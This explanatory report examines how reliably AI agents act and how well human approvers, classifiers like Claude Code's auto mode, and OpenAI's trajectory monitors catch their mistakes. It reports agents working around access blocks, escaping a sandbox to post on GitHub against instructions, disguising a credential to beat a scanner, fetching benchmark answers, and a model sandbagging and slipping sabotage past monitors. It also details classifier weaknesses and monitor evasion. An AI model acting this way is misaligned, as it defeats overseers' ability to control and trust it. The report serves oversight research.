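METR also runs tasks repeatedly, but it summarises the results as the length of task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of task length.

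METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for a 50% success rate and 15 minutes for 80%. The comparison is harder to make for newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in METR's current data, down from about 14.5 hours as first reported. It also notes that METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026 and that METR's report on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol contains no 80% figure. METR considers the trends at 50% and 80% very similar, which suggests that the gap between the two horizons is not closing as models improve.

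Neither horizon can establish a success rate of 99.99%. METR's suite has over a hundred tasks, so eight runs of each make roughly 1,000 runs per model. In that many runs, a system that fails once in 10,000 would most likely not fail at all, and neither would one that fails once in 5,000. Extrapolating doesn't help, because a logistic curve through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two estimates would reach 99.99% at tasks that take a person about 0.4 seconds, which is too short to read an instruction.

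The horizons also apply to whole tasks, not individual actions. If a task takes 1,000 actions and any failed action ruins it, a 50% success rate corresponds to a per-action reliability of about 99.93%, and an 80% rate to about 99.98%. But agents correct some of their mistakes, so their actions may fail more often than these figures suggest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. This doesn't contradict the Princeton study, because METR's paper explains why agents complete longer tasks, while the Princeton score is meant to measure what accuracy leaves out.

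Some recorded successes are not genuine either. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The Princeton researchers found a similar problem in GAIA. In an earlier version of their setup, agents could access a file containing the correct answer, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common answer-hosting sites before producing their final results.

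### Errors that make further errors more likely

An agent's own mistakes can make it less reliable later in the same task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested only how well models carry out a plan, by giving them both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Models still failed when a simple task became long enough. They were more likely to make a mistake when their context, the text they work from, contained their earlier mistakes. Context length alone did not explain this effect, and larger models showed it too.

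Suppose that an agent fails on average once in 1,000 actions until its first failure and once in 100 afterwards. Over a run of 1,000 actions, its chance of making no failures is 37%, the same as if failures were independent. But the average number of failures per run rises from 1 to about 4.3, and runs with at least one failure average nearly seven. An operator who tracked only the share of flawless runs would miss this difference.

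The effect also makes catching an early mistake more valuable to an operator than the harm from that mistake alone would suggest. Telling the agent about its error may not be enough if the faulty steps remain in its context. Deleting those steps and continuing from an earlier point, as Dubey did with flagged runs, would remove the apparent cause. However, Sinha and colleagues' finding does not show how much of Dubey's improvement came from this.

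Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers reduced the effect and allowed it to complete much longer tasks in one turn. The Princeton study also found reasoning models generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested 2025 models, so the effect may be weaker in current ones. They also stress that small gains in the success rate per step let models complete much longer tasks. If failures are independent, raising that rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

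### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without making a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that was right on 99% of moves and had no way to correct mistakes would have almost no chance of finishing it.

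MAKER divides the task into the smallest possible pieces and uses a separate model call for each move. The paper argues that short steps are much easier to check, and that although splitting the task creates a million places to fail, one long call also becomes less likely to be correct as it grows. Separate calls also avoid the problem that Sinha and colleagues found, as long as each call receives only what it needs for the next move and not the earlier mistakes.

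For each move, the system asks the model repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by K votes. If each answer is independently right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

With p at 99% and K at 3, the system chooses the wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, so it has only about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. With K at 4, it errs about once in 96 million steps, and the chance rises to about 99%. This takes only about four answers per step, because the system collects more only when the answers disagree.

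The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that on one step in 100,000 the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. Voting then makes the wrong answer more likely to win on those steps, and the system would fail on about ten of the million steps however large K is. MAKER therefore also discards answers whose form suggests a higher risk of error, especially of errors that several answers might share. Its success suggests that such steps were very rare in this puzzle, or that the system discarded the answers that would have made it fail.

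Ordinary agent work rarely meets all of these conditions. In the puzzle, the method of solution is known from the start, each step has one correct answer, and a short description of the disks contains everything needed to choose it. Two runs of the same agent can fix a bug with different code, so exact votes would not match even if both fixes were right. An agent often can't plan its steps in advance because they depend on what it finds in a file or what a customer says. If an instruction is ambiguous, every call may misread it the same way.

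Results from τ-bench suggest that voting may help little in such work. If GPT-5.5 ran each task three times, its scores imply that it solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, failed two or three every time, and had mixed results on the other five. A majority vote over the three runs would have solved either 19 or 21 tasks (73% or 81%), compared with an average of 79.5% for single runs, a gain of about one percentage point at best. Voting on each step could do better because it can correct a random error before the agent builds on it, but it could not correct a misunderstanding that all the answers share.

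Voting is more promising for a few narrow actions. Before an agent deletes a record or issues a refund, the operator could use several separate model calls to identify the record or calculate the amount, and let the action proceed only if the answers match. Software can compare these answers. At four calls each, checking the 8,000 irreversible actions in the million-action day would take 32,000 calls. Like MAKER's voting, this check happens before the agent acts. It would catch a miscalculated refund more reliably than one the customer was not owed.

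The experiment has influenced later theory, but supporting evidence from current models is harder to find. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of its own mathematical model, in which breaking up a task and cross-checking the parts keeps errors from accumulating. The paper describes the match as structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random answers while the mathematical model assumes logically sound checks. The paper excludes general debates between agents, whose messages can be persuasive but wrong, and does not repeat the million-step experiment.

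### What five runs can show about rare failures

Five runs are enough to reveal frequent failures. If an agent fails half the time on a task, the chance that at least one run fails is 97%. If it fails one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. If it fails one time in 10,000, that chance is 99.95%, so five runs would almost never distinguish a dangerous agent from a perfect one. After five clean runs of a single task, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate for that task is still 45%.

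Combining tasks gives a tighter bound. Five runs of each GAIA task make 825 runs, and if none contained a consequential failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 275 runs. But repeated runs of a task often have the same outcome. If the task alone determined whether such a failure occurred, the 825 runs would count as only 165 observations, and the bound would be about one in 55. Under the same assumption, the bound for the 26 τ-bench tasks would be about one in nine.

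More runs would help detect random failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs, or 182 of each GAIA task. They would still learn nothing about dangerous situations that are absent from all 165 tasks, such as a backup that shares a name with a scratch folder. Testing those situations requires more varied tasks, and it makes sense to concentrate the repeated runs on tasks that involve irreversible actions.

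Most benchmarks also don't count failures per action. GAIA checks the final answer and τ-bench checks the final database, so an agent could delete a record, restore it and still pass. Suppose 825 GAIA runs averaged 20 actions each, and an accurate check of all 16,500 actions found no failures. Even if the actions were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 5,500 actions, so the fleet that takes a million actions a day could still have about 180 failures a day.

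## Experiments on human approvers and automated reviewers

An operator who cannot rule out 180 failures a day needs a reviewer who can catch them. For coding agents, that reviewer has usually been the user, who is prompted to approve or refuse a proposed command. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people do this, as part of its case for making auto mode, an automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code.

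### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

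The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Sampling error is about two percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since they were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also try harder than usual, so the bias could go either way. The decline over a session might be partly because testers who clicked through quickly saw more prompts and so were more likely to reach 50.

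Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it does not say how many different commands the test used, how it chose them, or how often testers refused harmless ones. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without a false positive rate. This matters more for auto mode than for the testers, who clearly refused few commands.

The gap of 75 percentage points is probably too large to be explained by most of these problems. But the 13.6% figure is less useful as an estimate of what a careful engineer would catch when reviewing a change to a production system.

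### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied for decades how people monitor automated systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, because the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. She also cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it.

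Later experiments separated some of the causes. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people monitoring an automated system caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people can miss more targets simply because targets are rare. People searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

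If the same holds for agents, making an agent more reliable also makes its approver less attentive, which cancels some of the benefit. Suppose an improvement cuts dangerous actions from ten a month to one, and the approver's catch rate falls from 60% to 14%. The number of dangerous actions the approver misses falls from 4 to 0.86 a month, which is less than a fivefold reduction. It would have been tenfold if the catch rate had stayed at 60%.

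People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

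Some of their misses were arguably reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. With that action excluded, the group blocked 68%.

In another of Yan's groups, an AI model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The model made no dangerous mistakes, because it sent all seven unrequested actions to the participant. It sent only three of the 11 required ones. But participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions they received. An operator who tests only the model would greatly overestimate the protection this arrangement provides.

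People also caught more in a browser game that gave players 60 seconds to approve or refuse an agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. These players knew threats were coming but were under time pressure. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, performance fell measurably even within the minute. Two-thirds of players approved the most-missed command, which looked routine, although the malicious script it ran was visible above the prompt.

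The three tests used different people and different dangers, so they don't show how much of the difference in results comes from how rare the dangers were. They do suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human ability. But a person approving a reliable agent's actions is in a situation more like the testers' than the players', with long runs of harmless requests and no warning before a dangerous one.

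### What people and auto mode both missed

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
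| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of six. The chance of catching six or fewer would then be less than 1%, assuming the cases were independent of each other. That probability would be too low if the test repeated a small number of commands, because the 116 misses might then come from a few of them.

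Requiring approval from both reviewers would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would still have been 9.5%. People therefore added little mainly because they caught few commands of any kind, and partly because their misses overlapped with the automated reviewer's.

In the earlier example of database deletions, an automated check left an expected loss of $8.50 per deletion, and a person who caught half of the remaining failures saved $4.25. If the person caught only 5.2%, as the testers did, the saving would be about 44 cents, which pays for a few seconds of an engineer's time. A second review by a person makes sense only if it is much more careful than an ordinary permission prompt.

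### How auto mode decides

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic designed it mainly for two kinds of mistake. The first is when an agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. The second is when an agent misunderstands what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy.

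When the agent proposes an action, the software first checks whether it needs review. Reads, searches and edits inside the project are exempt. Users can add other exemptions, but auto mode does not apply those known to be broad enough to allow almost any code. All other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

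The March version of the classifier uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its fast filter and slower second stage have nearly the same instructions, which are to compare the action with more than 20 kinds of prohibited behaviour, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. A general request doesn't authorise every step the agent might choose, so "clean up my branches" is not permission to delete a batch of them.

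The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out the tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent still reads those results, so a separate scanner checks them first and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to redirect the agent.

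Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. Showing it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Even in the chosen version, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

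When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier also checks the assignment, because the subagent would otherwise treat it as a request from the user. When the subagent returns its work, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

### Error rates in Anthropic's tests

The false positive rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The 17% false negative rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to catch.

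Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders. The fast filter missed 1.8% of these, and the full system missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The company tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

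Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to the unseen attacks, the results on them are better evidence of a general improvement than a retest on the attacks it had seen would be.

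Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded. The test therefore shows that the models themselves resist these attacks, but it can show little about what auto mode adds. Commenting on the results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and said he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

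OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and no network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer refused seven of the other 720.

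The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that deleted or altered data, the second figure dropped to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these attacks because it judged the damage not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. A miss rate therefore depends on where the testers set the threshold for danger.

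### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

An independent test published in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues, gave a far worse result for auto mode. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

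Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the four tasks as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. It reports that 142 of the 253 actions went too far, and that auto mode blocked 27 of these. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

Exempt actions account for part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Agents made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which the classifier does not review. The published percentages imply that 51 of those edits went too far, and all 51 count as misses. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 64 of the 91 that went too far, or 70.3%. Counting the exempt edits raises the miss rate by about 11 percentage points.

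The other 53 points come mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's cases were actions that employees had already recognised as going too far. The stress test placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had agreed to. Anthropic had already identified this difficulty as the main cause of its misses. Ji and colleagues attribute their result to the different workload and say it does not contradict Anthropic's figure.

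| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went too far (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (April) | 142 | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (April) | 91 | 70.3% |
| Commands shown to testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |

The classifier was also more likely to block actions that affected many things at once. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the prompt concerned a single object, but 77.6% when the prompt covered the widest range. It blocked 34.8% of acceptable actions in high-risk environments, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones. It seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. It is therefore more likely to miss an agent that deletes one wrong record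 than one that deletes a thousand, even if the single record has no backup.

A Claude model labelled the actions in the stress test and people verified its labels, but reasonable people can disagree about what an ambiguous request permits. The agent and the classifier both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, so they could have misread a request in the same way. The test predates the improvements that Anthropic described in August, so the current miss rate may be lower.

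An operator's miss rate will depend on how clear its agents' instructions are. If one in ten dangerous actions came from ambiguous requests like those in the stress test, and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, auto mode would miss about 23%. If half came from such requests, it would miss 49%. Users can probably make ambiguous requests less common by naming exactly what the agent may change.

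### When the command does not show the effect

Both people and classifiers usually decide from the text of a command, which also limits them in a way that better attention or judgement can't fully overcome. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because its effect depends on a separate file in the project. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

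*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems in practice. It examined 290 reports of file damage, and user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those 105, and the prompt did not make the action's effect clear in 31 (some reports involved both).

Wu and colleagues instead propose running each command first in an isolated copy of the project. Their system records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether it tried to use the network. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

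To test this, they built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a protected file, and paired each with a safe version that used the same request and command. Their system allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the safe versions. Six existing systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block both versions of a task or neither. The comparison included auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier, so the results don't measure the performance of Anthropic's own version.

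The researchers designed these tasks around the weakness their system addresses. On a separate benchmark with a wider range of harms, the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks against 14.8% to 21.2%. The method also works only for effects the system can contain and undo. It can detect an agent's attempt to send data to an outside address, but it can't let a payment go through and then reverse it.

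Hidden effects probably don't explain most of the overlap between testers and auto mode in August, since Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. In ordinary work, though, hidden effects are another reason for an operator not to count a person and a classifier as two independent checks.

### Designing the work around the reviewer

Anthropic treats the poor performance of human approvers as a reason to hand routine approvals to a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues use similar evidence to argue instead that the design of agents weakens oversight, because developers build agents to complete tasks quickly but give users little help overseeing them. As routine approvals accumulate, people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

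In their account, the damage also lasts beyond a single session. People who stop doing a task themselves gradually lose the skill they need to judge whether an agent has done it well. If developers then use approvals as a sign of success when training new models, tired reviewers could teach agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. The August experiment supports only part of this argument. People missed more as a session went on, but the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to measure a loss of skill.

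It also compared auto mode with only one form of human review, a stream of separate prompts. Mitchell and colleagues instead recommend asking people only about decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions so that a reviewer can assess them together, and letting software check the rest. For important decisions, the reviewer could record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?"

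Other remedies would change how organisations manage reviewers. Reviewers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would have no output targets that reward quick approval and would not benefit personally from the actions they approve.

Breaks alone would not have solved the testers' problem, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking people to make fewer, better-chosen decisions seems more promising, because a larger share of the requests they saw would deserve attention. But people may not want to settle the routine cases in advance. When Yan let 35 participants set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions sent to them for approval, a higher share than in either of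 the other two groups. Participants in all three groups still felt highly in control.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine, but with an agent they must authorise actions in a plan already under way. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that explanations are enough when tired users rarely read them closely. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Their position paper draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction, and does not test the remedies on people who supervise agents.

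Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators test their own reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether the reviewers catch them. Twenty planted requests would be enough to reveal a large difference between reviewers. A reviewer who catches half of all dangers would catch more than five of the 20 about 98% of the time, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers would do so only about 4% of the time. The planted requests must be harmless if approved, as they were in Anthropic's study. Operators should also tell reviewers that they use planted requests, since the researchers warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Planted errors might also improve reviewers' attention, because reviewers would see requests that look dangerous more often.

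## What developers' records of deployed agents show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from agents in daily use. Records like these cover far more actions than any experiment, and the actions have real consequences. But nobody knows how many of the actions were dangerous, so the share that reviewers caught can't be calculated as it can in a test where the operator plants the dangerous requests.

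### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

OpenAI's employees use coding agents that can reach some of the company's internal systems. The agents can read the code and documentation of some safeguards and sometimes try to change them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor the company disclosed in March 2026. After a session ends, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. It assigns each case a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end and sends serious cases to people.

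The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic, and the rest comes mostly from unusual or local setups. In five months it processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If the monitor had flagged 0.4% of harmless trajectories, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocks harmless actions, ten million trajectories would have produced 40,000 alerts. The monitor therefore raises few false alarms at this level. This could be because it is very accurate, or because its threshold is so high that it misses many real problems.

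The alerts have helped OpenAI find the causes of incidents. One agent received an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it, at one point splitting its work into smaller steps so that none looked suspicious. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged such workarounds and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

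### What zero top-severity alerts can show

"Tens of millions" means at least ten million trajectories. With no top-severity cases among ten million, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on their rate of about one in 3.3 million trajectories. The record is therefore consistent with an underlying rate of up to three such cases every five months. If the monitor misses some cases, the bound is higher.

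| Share of top-severity cases caught | Upper bound per trajectory | Equivalent number in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |

OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the monitor's false negative rate on real traffic with confidence. It reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. If there were 20 such reports, the monitor could still miss 14% of similar cases. Employees report only what they notice, and an agent that was hiding something would be harder for both them and the monitor to catch. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

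OpenAI designed the top level for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent knowingly works against its users. An agent that deleted a database by mistake might not reach that level, so the count of zero does not rule out consequential failures.

### A model that monitors its own kind

When OpenAI announced the monitor, critics objected that the company was using its latest model to watch agents built on similar models. If one of those models began to scheme, the monitor might not report it.

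A researcher who worked on the system accepted that OpenAI needs to watch for collusion and measure it. He argued that the most powerful models are still the best monitors on balance, and said that several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory. He added that the main problem so far had been agents too intent on completing their tasks, not agents with hidden aims.

The last point is reasonable for the failures OpenAI has seen. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish a job usually leaves evidence in its tool calls, and there is no obvious reason for a second model to conceal it. But this does not resolve the objection, because the evidence that agents have no hidden aims comes largely from the monitors, and a monitor that covered up scheming would also produce a record that showed none. Older models help only if they make different mistakes, and the studies of correlated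 errors suggest that different models often make the same ones. Planting examples of scheming in the records would be a better test, but the examples would have to resemble real scheming.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

The March monitor read whole sessions, but only after they had ended. This delay matters more when an agent works for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, this model often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

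In one case, an agent had instructions to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat application. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the agent followed the benchmark's instructions over its own. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A person could have stepped in during that hour if an alert had come in time.

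In another case, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected a credential, so the agent disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. The agent stated in its comments and its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI concludes that checking individual actions is no longer enough for such agents. In the scanner case, the second attempt was suspicious because it followed a block. A reviewer who saw only the second attempt would not have known about the block.

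The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. When the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also wrote that safeguards must work as fast as the agents. But pausing leaves the decision to a user who may be as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

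Reading whole trajectories can take a lot of compute. If a monitor reread the entire record after each of 1,000 actions, it would read about 500,000 action records. Rereading after every 50 actions would reduce the total to 10,500, but the agent could take 49 actions between checks. An operator can avoid this trade-off by keeping a short running summary, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor does, or by checking the trajectory immediately before any irreversible action.

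OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. The size of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI gives no counts and the agent did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the agent was allowed to stop on one machine, but it timed out before taking effect. A low severity rating may be fair if nothing important was running there. But an operator who wants to estimate the risk of rare, serious failures should rate near misses by the damage they could have done.

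OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Four weeks without a serious case would be encouraging, but would still be consistent with an average rate of one day in ten having a serious case.

### When the reasoning reveals less

Both of OpenAI's monitoring systems have depended partly on what agents write in their chains of thought. In the March discussion, someone asked how the company tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher answered that a model would first have to devise such an attack. He expected the monitors to detect the plan, since models at the time seemed to have little control over their written reasoning.

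OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

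OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write out longer plans to carry them out. This is only partly reassuring for an operator, because deleting a table or emailing a file to the wrong person takes little reasoning.

Lower monitorability also makes other statistics harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. The expected number of correct flags is

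flags = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share detected

Flag counts alone are not enough to tell whether a model misbehaved less or the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved in two tasks out of 1,000, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, Sol would receive about 86 flags and Astra about 43. There is no evidence that this happened. The evasion results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra better aligned.

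Reasoning that reveals a violation is still strong evidence of one, but innocent-looking reasoning has become weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If 90% of violations show up in the reasoning, a clean record lowers the odds of a violation tenfold, but if only half show up, it halves them. Monitors therefore need to rely more on evidence that the agent's wording cannot change, such as which files it altered and where it sent data. OpenAI says the results show that auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought are important. It has also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

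### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

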